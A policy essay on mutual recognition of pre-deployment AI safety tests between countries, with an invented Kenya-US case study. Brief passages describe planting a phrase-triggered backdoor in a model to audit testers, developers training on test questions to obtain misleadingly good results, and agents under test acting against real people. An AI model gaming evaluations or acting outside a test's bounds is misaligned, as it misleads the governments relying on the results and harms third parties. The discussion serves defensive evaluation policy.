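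Europe and the United States have relied on each other's aircraft certification for decades, during which flying became much safer, so one disaster cannot settle whether countries should rely on each other's approvals. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes modeling the approval of frontier AI on the FAA's process, calls that process "remarkably successful" and notes that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. In January 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people. More importantly for a host country, the count leaves out the 346 people who died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because neither airline was American. A country's domestic safety record can therefore be excellent even when a product it certified has killed people abroad.

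The MAX case is stronger evidence against a home tester that depends on the developer than against home testing in general. Chinese or European authorities could have made the same mistake with their own manufacturers if they had delegated as much. The case for early testing is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because aviation authorities could stop the harm within three days of the second crash by grounding the aircraft, but no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

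### The parts of the 1998 agreement that never worked

The MAX was a failure of a system that the EU and the United States both used. Another of their recognition agreements was barely put into practice. In May 1998 they signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998), which covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices.

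The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* let European laboratories check products against American rules before export, and American laboratories check products against European rules. Neither side had to accept the other's standards. The parts on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked, and NIST still supports them on the American side, but the parts on electrical safety, medical devices and medicine factories did not work.

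The US-EU arrangement on electrical safety failed because the two sides disagreed over who would approve the laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent certification of 37 types of product used at work, according to *Fair Trade*, an article in the American trade magazine EC&M. OSHA's rules make it responsible for recognising each laboratory that certifies these products. The Europeans expected it to rely on their governments' visits to European laboratories. In January 2003 the EU suspended its obligations under the arrangement. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union accused the United States of failing to follow the agreed procedures and failing to keep the legal powers needed to carry them out. The Council said that "numerous consultations" had not resolved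 the dispute.

European exporters had more to gain than American ones from mutual recognition of electrical safety tests. European law lets manufacturers of most electrical goods declare for themselves that a product is safe, so an American exporter gained little from having a recognised laboratory at home. A European exporter, however, stood to save the cost of an American certificate. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, would have taken on the risk of trusting unfamiliar laboratories with almost no benefit to American companies. It later considered accepting manufacturers' own declarations, as Europe does, but kept its requirement for independent certification.

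In Europe, private companies, which manufacturers choose and pay, review most medical devices that need an outside check. In the United States, the FDA does most of that work itself. TACD objected that the agreement moved a public duty to private bodies in another country. The FDA publicly supported the agreement, but MD+DI, a trade magazine, noted that many FDA staff privately disagreed.

The agreement set a three-year transition for the two sides to build confidence through joint work, but this was not enough time. At the end of 2002, a progress report by the FDA, NIST and the European Commission was still describing preparations. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reports that the two sides had not finished listing the bodies whose work they would accept. This part of the agreement never came into full operation.

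The part on medicine factories also stalled, and EMA describes it as "never fully implemented". It is the only one of the three parts that the two sides revived, in an agreement that took effect in 2017. By then they had worked together on inspections for years. In 2012 Congress had also given the FDA explicit power to recognise foreign inspections, so the agency no longer had to fit a trade agreement around its existing duties.

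The new text also required less. The FDA only has to find a foreign authority "capable", which does not require identical procedures, and it can limit that finding to certain products. The agreement could start with eight countries rather than all of them at once. It also covered an area where both regulators were duplicating each other's work and wanted to stop, whereas OSHA in 1998 had little to gain from European laboratories.

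## What accepting a foreign AI test would require

The FDA can rely on French factory inspections because its agreement with the EU specifies who may inspect, what an inspection report means and what either side can do if it has doubts. Governments have no such agreement for pre-deployment tests of AI models. The EU's AI Act provides for foreign testers, but only for other AI products.

### What the AI Act allows

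The Act treats general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces. Some high-risk systems need a check by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Under *Article 39*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a body outside the EU can do the check if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets European requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127* of the same text says the Commission should pursue such agreements.

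The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, but none seems to cover AI so far. They deal with older kinds of products, such as telecommunications equipment and medicines. There has been little reason to extend them to AI quickly, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems and many developers will be able to assess their own high-risk systems anyway.

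Even a new agreement under Article 39 would not let CAISI's test of a frontier model count in Europe. General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act, under which the developer tests the model and the AI Office supervises. That chapter has no notified bodies or certificates, so there is no outside assessment that CAISI's test could replace. Government testers don't certify models either. Out-Law News reported that, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the British government ruled out having its institute do so.

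*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025), an academic paper, proposes mutual recognition agreements that would let a model approved under one set of rules, such as the AI Act, operate in American and Asian markets. But because the EU does not approve frontier models before release and the United States has no formal procedure for doing so, a host country could accept only the testers' findings, not an approval.

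The EU's code of practice offers a less formal way to have foreign test results considered. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers attach any available reports from their outside evaluators to the report they send the AI Office. The evaluators need expertise, good information security and a promise to protect commercial secrets. The code doesn't specify whether a government body can serve as an evaluator, so an American company could try offering CAISI's findings as its outside evaluation. The AI Office could decide how much weight to give them, and it would see them only if the company was free to pass them on.

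### What trade rules ask

The World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers to trade call on governments to accept equivalent foreign test results. A government may first check whether the foreign tester is competent and likely to remain so, and accreditation counts as evidence of this. The rules also encourage governments to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks.

These rules probably do not apply to most frontier models. A conformity assessment determines whether a product meets a requirement, whereas a test of hacking ability with no pass mark only measures that ability. The case for applying the rules would be stronger if the host had set a limit, such as allowing no more than 5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks to succeed.

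The rules also apply only to goods. When a firm in Brazil sends questions to a model in Virginia, it seems to be buying a computer service. A phone with the same model installed counts as a good. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, and WTO members have discussed how to treat electronic deliveries since 1998 without reaching agreement. A company that offers one model in all three ways could face different trade rules for each.

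The WTO's agreement on services requires less. Under it, a government "may" recognise licences, certificates and qualifications from another country, and it is mainly about suppliers, such as foreign accountants, rather than the safety of what they sell. A government that recognises one country's credentials has to give other interested members a chance to negotiate something comparable. So if Britain agreed to accept American tests, South Korea might be able to ask for talks about accepting Korean ones. Both agreements also have security exceptions, which a government would probably invoke for a model it thought could help with weapons. A developer therefore could not count on trade law to make a host country accept its home country's test.

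### Agreeing on risks and thresholds

The governments would have to write the terms themselves, starting with the risks to cover. The code has a list that several American developers have already accepted: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the two sides would need to define what the tester measures precisely enough that two laboratories could both measure it. For example, they could replace "hacking ability", which is too vague, with "the share of these 60 tasks that the model solves within ten attempts, with its filters off".

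Thresholds are harder to agree on, but the host can accept a measurement and keep its own limit. In *Looking ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider how closely the AI Office and AISI could work together, from full collaboration to deliberate separation. Their table of ideas has the two bodies align their methods so that each can recognise the other's risk measurements, but lists tailoring thresholds as work to keep separate. This division seems right, as long as the tester reports the score and not just that it was below the threshold.

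An agreement could cover one risk at first and add others later, much as the FDA limited its recognition of some inspectorates to certain medicines. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly in Beijing with contributors from Britain, France and elsewhere, recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring "mutual recognition of results". The contributors did not speak for their governments, but their advice suggests that experts in China as well as in the West are interested in recognition.

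### Approving and auditing the testers

The host must then decide whether to trust the people who run the test. The draft scoring system from the European Commission's AI Office includes evaluators' independence from the developer. A government institute would probably score well on this but could still be under pressure from its own ministers. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of testing institutes. That does not mean CAISI would alter a result, but a host should ask whether a minister can dismiss an institute's director over a finding, and whether the institute needs political permission to send a bad result abroad.

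Auditors also have to check whether the institute is good at finding dangers, which they can't learn from its manuals. One way would be to train an open-weight model to give harmful help whenever a request contains a certain phrase, then give it to the institute with an unaltered copy and see whether testers find the difference. Medical laboratories take similar tests, using samples whose contents the organisers know. A bad result would be a strong reason not to rely on the institute, but a good one would not prove that it finds most real dangers, because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

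Staff visits would also help. When the American and British institutes became partners in 2024, they planned a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise and possible staff exchanges, according to the US Department of Commerce. The announced plans did not require either side to accept the other's results, but a British tester who spent a month at CAISI would have a good idea of how far to trust its work.

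The host would have few shared standards to audit against. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It covers tests that a computer can run and grade with existing questions. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, the parts a host would care about most.

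For now, a host country could accept a foreign test of an AI agent because it knows the testers' work, but hardly because they followed an agreed method. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models alone, but had not settled how. It later said that further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American draft guidance on automated tests, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

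### Running the test

The host wants to compare results across models, which favours identical conditions, but a tester who gives every model the same prompts may miss what some of them can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should always grade answers in the same way but can vary the prompts and settings when they want to know the most a model can do. An agreement could fix the grading rules and let testers adapt the rest, provided they record each change and its effect.

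It could also copy several conditions from the code. The code says testers should bring out at least as much of a model's ability as likely attackers could. It also bars developers from storing or analysing outside testers' questions without the testers' consent. A company that saw the questions could train its model to answer them safely, and both governments would get a misleadingly good result.

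Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability acted against real people outside the test. A host country that relies on another country's test has no control over it, even if the agent breaks into computers in the host country. The agreement should require testers to isolate risky agents from the internet or limit them to approved systems, and to warn any country whose systems an agent reaches. It should also settle who pays for any damage.

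### What the report should contain

A host learns little from a score if it doesn't know how the testers got it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that they developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They designed it for question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities, but much of it would suit other tests, such as the items on what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and on whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. The standard covers only reporting, so a tester can follow it perfectly and still have run a poor test.

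Even small changes to a test can make its scores misleading to compare. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into open-ended questions for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but comparing o3's score with scores on the original test would have misled readers.

The table shows what a short report to a host could contain. Heron 1 is an invented model, and so are its results.

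| Item | Entry for Heron 1 |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Build of 26 February 2027, with its system prompt and a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Safeguards | Off for the hacking and weapons tests; on, as planned for launch, for the jailbreak tests |
| Access | Questions and answers plus next-word probabilities, for 20 business days; no copy of the weights |
| Elicitation | Prompts refined on 20 separate practice tasks; standard hacking tools; ten attempts per task |
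| Result | Solved 22 of 60 hacking tasks: 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 49% |
| Withheld | The hacking tasks, and all scores on weapons questions |
| When the result lapses | After more training, new tools or a larger computing budget, and in any case on 30 September 2027 |

The confidence interval gives a range for how the model might have scored on other tasks of the same kind. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may be no better. The interval doesn't account for weak elicitation, so the test report has to describe elicitation separately.

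The safeguards entry is just as important. The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluations separate a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are on. A host needs the first figure to judge what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak, and the second to judge what its citizens are likely to meet in ordinary use.

### Secrets

Home governments will leave some findings out of the test results they share. The EU's code already lets developers black out parts of their reports to the AI Office if their own country's national security laws require it. If CAISI found that a model was useful for making nerve agents, the AI Office might learn only that something had been withheld.

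McCaslin and colleagues suggest making such gaps less worrying by having a company show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in its public report. Governments could do the same for each other. If the United States were willing to show a weapons finding to Britain but not to Kenya, AISI could read it and tell Kenya whether the evidence supported CAISI's conclusion. Kenya would have two governments' assessments of the result, but it still would not have seen the evidence. If no outsider had read the finding, Kenya should treat the risk as one it had not checked and decide whether it trusted CAISI enough to go ahead.

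Warnings need a faster route, so the agreement could require the home government to tell the host about a serious danger within a day of finding it, even if it could not explain how it knew.

A developer's trade secrets raise a different problem, because they belong to the company. Details of a model's design, or of how testers got past its filters, could help competitors and attackers, and the company may have shown them to CAISI on condition that CAISI not share them. The simplest solution is to name the host governments in the company's testing agreement, so that the company consents to sharing at the start. The host would have to promise confidentiality, and might need to change its law if citizens could otherwise obtain the report under freedom-of-information rules.

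Testers also need to keep some material secret. The Canadian institute recommends keeping a large share of test questions private to keep them out of models' training data. It also suggests sharing more sensitive material with trusted governments than with the public, and reporting vulnerabilities to the developer, who can fix them. CAISI could tell the host how it wrote the hacking tasks in Heron's report and share a few examples.

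### The host's answer

After reading the report, the host can accept the findings, ask questions or run its own tests. It could also combine these, for example by accepting the hacking score, asking for more detail on jailbreaks and testing local languages itself. As with inspections of medicine factories, accepting the findings should mean that the host relies on the facts but makes its own decision about the product.

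Questions about a foreign test can take little work to answer. Under the code, developers send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. A host could ask the home tester for 50 such transcripts and have its own staff grade them. If their grades often differed from the originals, the host would have found a problem without running the model.

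A safety case could combine evidence from the home and host countries. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building safety cases from modules that each country can include or adapt. The home government's report could supply the modules on weapons and hacking, and each host could add one on its languages or its power grid.

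The host should have a deadline to reply, perhaps ten business days, or developers could wait indefinitely. It is harder to say what should happen if the host misses it. If silence counts as acceptance, an understaffed host will accept reports that nobody has read, but if it counts as refusal, that host will block models by accident. A reasonable compromise would be to let the launch go ahead and allow the host to ask questions and add tests later. This would not work for open-weight models, so their developers should have to wait a little longer.

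### Updates and expiry

A host country that accepts a foreign test would need a rule for which changes to the model require a new one. An aircraft design may stay in production for decades, but a developer can change an online model overnight without changing its name. Testers could not keep up if every change required a full test, but without any retesting the report would soon describe a version no longer in use.

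The code has workable rules for this. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reasons can include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a serious incident with a similar model. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month from release.

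The code also lets developers do less when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no known change that would materially increase the risk. A recognition agreement could use the same idea to sort updates:

- For a change that could not plausibly affect the risks, such as a new interface colour, the developer does nothing.
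- For a small change to the model or its safeguards, the home tester repeats the quick tests and tells the host the result.
- For new tools, a clear rise in dangerous abilities or a weaker safeguard, the home tester runs a new full test of the affected risks.

Testers should compare each update with the last version that went through a full test. Suppose each of five updates raises a model's hacking score by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Testers who compare each update only with the version before it would see no important change, even though the score has risen by ten points in total. The code limits this drift by requiring that the older model in the comparison either completed the full assessment itself or was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025.

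A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If someone publishes a better way to get agents to find software flaws, an earlier low hacking score may now understate what attackers can do with the model. This is the best argument for giving results an expiry date. Six months is a rough guess at how long a result stays useful, and a shorter period might suit hacking tests, because hacking methods have been changing faster.

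The host must also be able to tell when a developer has updated a model. The host itself can check the fingerprint of an open-weight model. For an online model, it depends on the developer's word, though it could ask the model the same few hundred questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers.

### Suspending acceptance

The host needs a way to stop relying on a tester without ending the whole agreement. Good reasons to do so would include a refused audit, a serious danger that the home government concealed, or evidence that officials had changed a finding. The host could suspend acceptance of test results for one risk and still accept them for the others. It should give its reasons and say what would restore its trust.

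A host country can credibly threaten to suspend recognition only if it can do without the foreign test. A country that had closed its own laboratory to save money would have to choose between accepting results it no longer believed and having none. A country with a laboratory might still lack models to test, because a home government that objected to losing recognition could ask its developers to withhold them, as the White House did with AISI in September 2026.

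The host should therefore secure its own access in the same agreement, including a period after suspension when developers must still let it test. Washington could break this promise, but the promise would at least be in writing. The host could also arrange to use a third country's tests in the meantime.

### One model through the procedure

Suppose the United States and Kenya have signed an agreement like this, and a Kenyan law lets the country's regulator keep an untested model off the market. The American developer of Heron 1 plans to launch it in both countries on Monday 10 May 2027. The agreement, the law and all the figures are invented.

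CAISI tests Heron from 1 to 26 March and sends its report to Nairobi on 31 March. It withholds the weapons scores, but AISI has read them and confirms that they support CAISI's conclusion that Heron adds little to what a trained chemist can already find. Kenya has until 14 April to answer. On 9 April it accepts the findings on weapons and general hacking, and says it will test two things that CAISI did not cover.

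From 12 to 23 April, Kenyan testers give Heron 400 harmful requests in Swahili and the same 400 in English, using the developer's servers. Heron helps with 36 of the Swahili requests (9%) and 8 of the English ones (2%). Kenya's limit is 5%. In the second test, the testers build a copy of the control software that a regional power company uses and see whether Heron can break into it. Heron completes 1 of 12 attacks.

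The developer improves its Swahili filter by 30 April. The next week, Kenya tries 400 new requests, so that the filter can't pass just by recognising the old ones, and Heron helps with 8 of them. CAISI repeats its automated jailbreak tests to check that the new filter has not weakened the other filters. Kenya's tests don't delay the launch, which goes ahead on 10 May as planned, and the better Swahili filter protects Americans too.

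The developer schedules an update, Heron 1.1, for 10 August. The new version can work on a task for much longer and can operate other software, so the old hacking result lapses. In June CAISI repeats the 60 hacking tasks as a quick check, and the new version solves 31, or 52%. The confidence interval, 39% to 64%, overlaps with the earlier one, so the rise could be due to chance. But the quick check is meant to show that the model has not become more dangerous, and this result does not show that, so CAISI runs a new full hacking test and reports on 19 July. It does not repeat the weapons test, because a quick check found no change there.

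Kenya repeats its own infrastructure test, and Heron 1.1 completes 4 of the 12 attacks. Kenya could delay the update, but attackers elsewhere would still get it. Kenya instead tells the power company in mid-July which flaws Heron found, giving the company about four weeks to fix them. The update comes out on time.

On 21 September the power company's own Heron agent misreads a maintenance order in Swahili and cuts off electricity to a city for six hours. The agreement takes its incident-reporting deadlines from the EU's code, which gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or property, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).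 Heron's developer reports the power cut to Kenya and CAISI on 23 September.

The next day Kenya withdraws its acceptance of Heron 1.1 for use in essential services. Shops and schools can keep using the model, because the incident is weak evidence about the risks there. The investigators find that nobody had tested whether Heron could operate the control software safely for an honest user who wrote in Swahili. Kenya's Swahili test checked whether Heron would refuse harmful requests, and its infrastructure test checked whether Heron could attack the control software.

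In October Kenya tests that, and the developer changes the agent so that a person must confirm any command that would cut off power. Kenya restores its acceptance on 12 November, and the developer's final report is due by 11 January 2028. Kenya never suspends its recognition of CAISI, because CAISI's report was accurate and did not cover the Kenyan power company's software. If CAISI had seen Heron make the same mistake in March and left it out of the report, Kenya would have had good reason to stop accepting CAISI's tests of all other American models too.

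## How countries could agree to share the testing

The invented agreement over Heron 1 bound only two countries. If each of the ten members of the international testing network signed a similar agreement with every other member, they would need 45 agreements. Thirty countries would need 435, and each country would have to audit the testers of the other 29. Researchers have proposed several ways for many countries to share this work under one arrangement. Governments have begun to discuss the idea too, but only in general terms.

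### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to their own governments. The plan works roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees advanced civilian AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and licenses its own developers.
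3. The organisation examines each country's laws and regulators, and certifies the country if they meet the standards.
4. Members ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if anyone used AI from those countries to make them.
5. Members can also stop exporting specialised hardware, such as AI chips, to uncertified countries.

The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

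The organisation would add an audit of the home government to home-country testing. Suppose a Canadian company builds a frontier model. The Canadian government would license the company and make sure the model was tested. The organisation's auditors would not examine the model itself, but they would check that Canadian law required the test and that the regulator had enough staff and power to act on a bad result. Kenya could then rely on the Canadian test because outsiders had examined the Canadian government.

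If an international organisation certifies countries, model weights and trade secrets stay at home. A government that would never let foreign inspectors into a laboratory might let them read its laws and interview its officials. The organisation could also be small, since few countries have frontier developers. Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in training, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). That threshold would now also cover many models well behind the frontier.

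The plan borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it can't ground an airline. Individual governments enforce the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021, then changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

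It also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Officials from member countries review each other's laws and enforcement, and the task force puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a listing cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan completed 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022 to get off the list.

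For AI, the pressure to join would grow as more countries joined. Suppose a country's companies export £10 billion of AI products a year and meeting the standards would cost them £1 billion (both figures are invented). If members buy 5% of those exports, staying out costs £0.5 billion, so the country stays out. If they buy 30%, staying out costs £3 billion, so it joins and adds to the pressure on the next country. The first members have the least leverage, so the plan needs a large market early.

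Control over chips might provide leverage sooner. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar arrangement in which an International AI Agency certifies national rules and uncertified countries can't import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps of the AI hardware supply chain have only one to three companies each. The governments that control those companies could impose the ban without waiting for most of the world to join. But the United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so the threat of a ban would put little extra pressure on China unless the United States was willing to lift those restrictions in return for certification.

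### Where country certification would struggle

The United States would be the first problem. No American statute requires a test, so the country would fail today if the standards required a law on testing. Members would then have to ban products made with American AI or relax the standards. A ban would probably hurt the members more, since they would lose most of the best models, and everyone involved would know it. The United States could also refuse the audit and dare the members to act.

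The United States has accepted this kind of review in finance, where it helped write the rules. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave it the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies. That didn't put it on the task force's grey list, which depends on a country's wider record. Congress passed a law to close the gap in January 2021. The law's reporting rules took effect in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. So a great power may accept an audit and even act on it, but other countries can't count on the reform lasting.

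An audit of a country's rules can also miss a bad test. The United States was in good standing with ICAO when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Limiting audits to civilian AI leaves another gap. Armed forces buy the same models as everyone else, so a government could keep auditors away from its most important tests by calling them military.

A careful company in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers because of its government's failings. The United States created a similar problem when it banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the way it ran the scheme, partly because the ban shut out boats with turtle-safe nets if their country had no certificate. The judges accepted a revised scheme in 2001. An AI organisation could make a similar concession by letting a company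 from an uncertified country have its model tested in a certified one.

The import ban would be hard to apply even to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump or write the software in a car. For downloadable models, there may be no import to stop. If China lost its certificate, members could forbid their companies to sell products built on Kimi K3, and large companies would probably obey. But anyone could still download the weights, and criminals would have no reason to follow the rule. A chip ban would make it harder to serve such a model to millions of people, but an attacker could still run it on a few rented machines.

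### Joint tests by allied governments

Allied governments could instead test models together. Scholefield and colleagues propose the most ambitious version, a treaty under which an international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the most powerful models and of their developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Belfield proposes a more gradual start, in which national institutes would run their first evaluations and build up their network before any agency monitored compliance.

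With joint testing, each government sees the evidence itself, so it has to take less on trust. Governments can also divide the work. Over the same three weeks, American testers could examine what a model knows about weapons, British testers how well it can hack, and Singaporean testers how it performs in Asian languages. Each team could send a few people to watch the others. The American and British institutes have already tested models together without a treaty.

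The main objection to joint testing is that it depends on the home government's goodwill, which Britain briefly lost in September 2026. A treaty could secure access, but including the power to pause development would make it much harder to sign, because Washington would have to let foreign officials help decide whether an American company could go on building a model. AISI's tests cannot certify a model as safe, yet the network would have to decide whether models are safe. Audits of security and management would help, but they can't make up for a weak test of what the model can do.

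Countries outside the alliance would still depend on what its members chose to share. If the United States and Britain tested a system jointly, Kenya might get a summary with the same gaps as a summary of an American test, though it would at least know that two governments had endorsed the results.

### Private evaluators with licences in several countries

In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "global regulatory markets" for AI safety. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private firms to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these firms, which could each hold licences from several governments. An evaluator licensed by Britain, Kenya and Brazil could test a frontier model once and send its report to all three.

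Licensing private evaluators suits small countries best. Brazil could examine a few evaluators instead of building a laboratory, and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. A private firm can also pay specialists more than most governments can, and it has less reason than a national institute to protect a national champion.

But the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator known for finding problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Governments could limit this by assigning evaluators or paying them from a levy on developers. They would find it harder to get around the evaluator's nationality. An American firm has to obey American export controls, so the US government might be able to send it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June and stop it from sharing findings with Kenya's government. Private firms also mostly lack the classified knowledge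 needed to test for the worst weapons risks.

Governments have long let private inspectors, called classification societies, survey ships on their behalf, and one society may work for dozens of governments. In December 1999 the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke up off Brittany and polluted the French coast. French courts later convicted RINA, along with the oil company Total and others. A country that accepts such certificates needs a way to punish a careless inspector abroad. A small AI evaluator, though, could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a serious accident.

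### One international tester

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. They imagined an authority that could inspect the most capable systems, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Scholefield and colleagues describe plans by Miotti and Wasil, and by Bilge, that go further by allowing only an international institution to develop models above a certain size.

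A single international testing body would spare developers from going through one national test after another. Sierra Leone would get the same report as France, and testers who answered to many governments would have less reason to favour one country's companies. National institutes now compete for the few people who are very good at this work, and a single body could hire them.

Countries with frontier developers would have to give this body access to their most valuable models, and perhaps to secrets about weapons. Nuclear inspection is a discouraging precedent, because the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer. North Korea, which was not one of the five, expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002. On the same terms, an AI testing body could examine models in other countries, but the countries where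 companies build the strongest models could withhold them.

Its members would also have to agree on which models to examine and what to do with the results. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also cite Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti proposes designing tests whose results could persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices do better with the model. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, so it would suit one shared tester better than thirty national ones.

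Joint testing looks easiest to expand now, because the institutes exist and have worked together. Country certification may be more useful later to the many host countries that will never take part in a joint test, but it would have to begin with standards the United States was willing to meet. Governments could also combine the two by letting teams from several countries watch a home government's test and report on how well it went.

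### What governments have agreed

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) by consensus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). In them, the ministers ask each member to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though members can still take part in international discussions. MeriTalk reports that the principles favour existing rules for each industry over new requirements.

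The ministers worded the principles as things they "aim to" do, so the principles can't oblige a country to accept a foreign test. The principles still allow a country to accept one, since a country that accepts foreign findings but keeps the power to block a model gives up little sovereignty. But a government that wants to refuse an international audit can now quote a text that every G20 member accepted.

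Later that month, leaders and ministers from about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China and Britain had not signed by 22 September.

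The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They did not specify who would make the tests mandatory or promise to pass a law. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross agreed thresholds. Such an institution sounds more like an auditor than a laboratory that tests models itself. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", which would presumably often mean using foreign testers, but none of them agreed to accept any particular tester's results.

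The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Élysée's version is *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and signatories. Nine governments signed it, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories.

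The developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company could decide that a particular test was inappropriate and still claim to have kept its promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed both the declaration and the September call, but the declaration is weaker on testing, perhaps because the companies would not have signed stronger terms.

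Still, the Paris text lays some groundwork for recognition. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and want test results to be more comparable across countries. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository. If they do, a Kenyan official could compare several reports on the same model without asking anyone's permission. They also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a government could choose to recognise a foreign standard. No clause requires a government to do so, or to accept another government's test.

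Three days later Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers subjects including AI security and international governance. It sets out a plan to cooperate but is not a recognition agreement.

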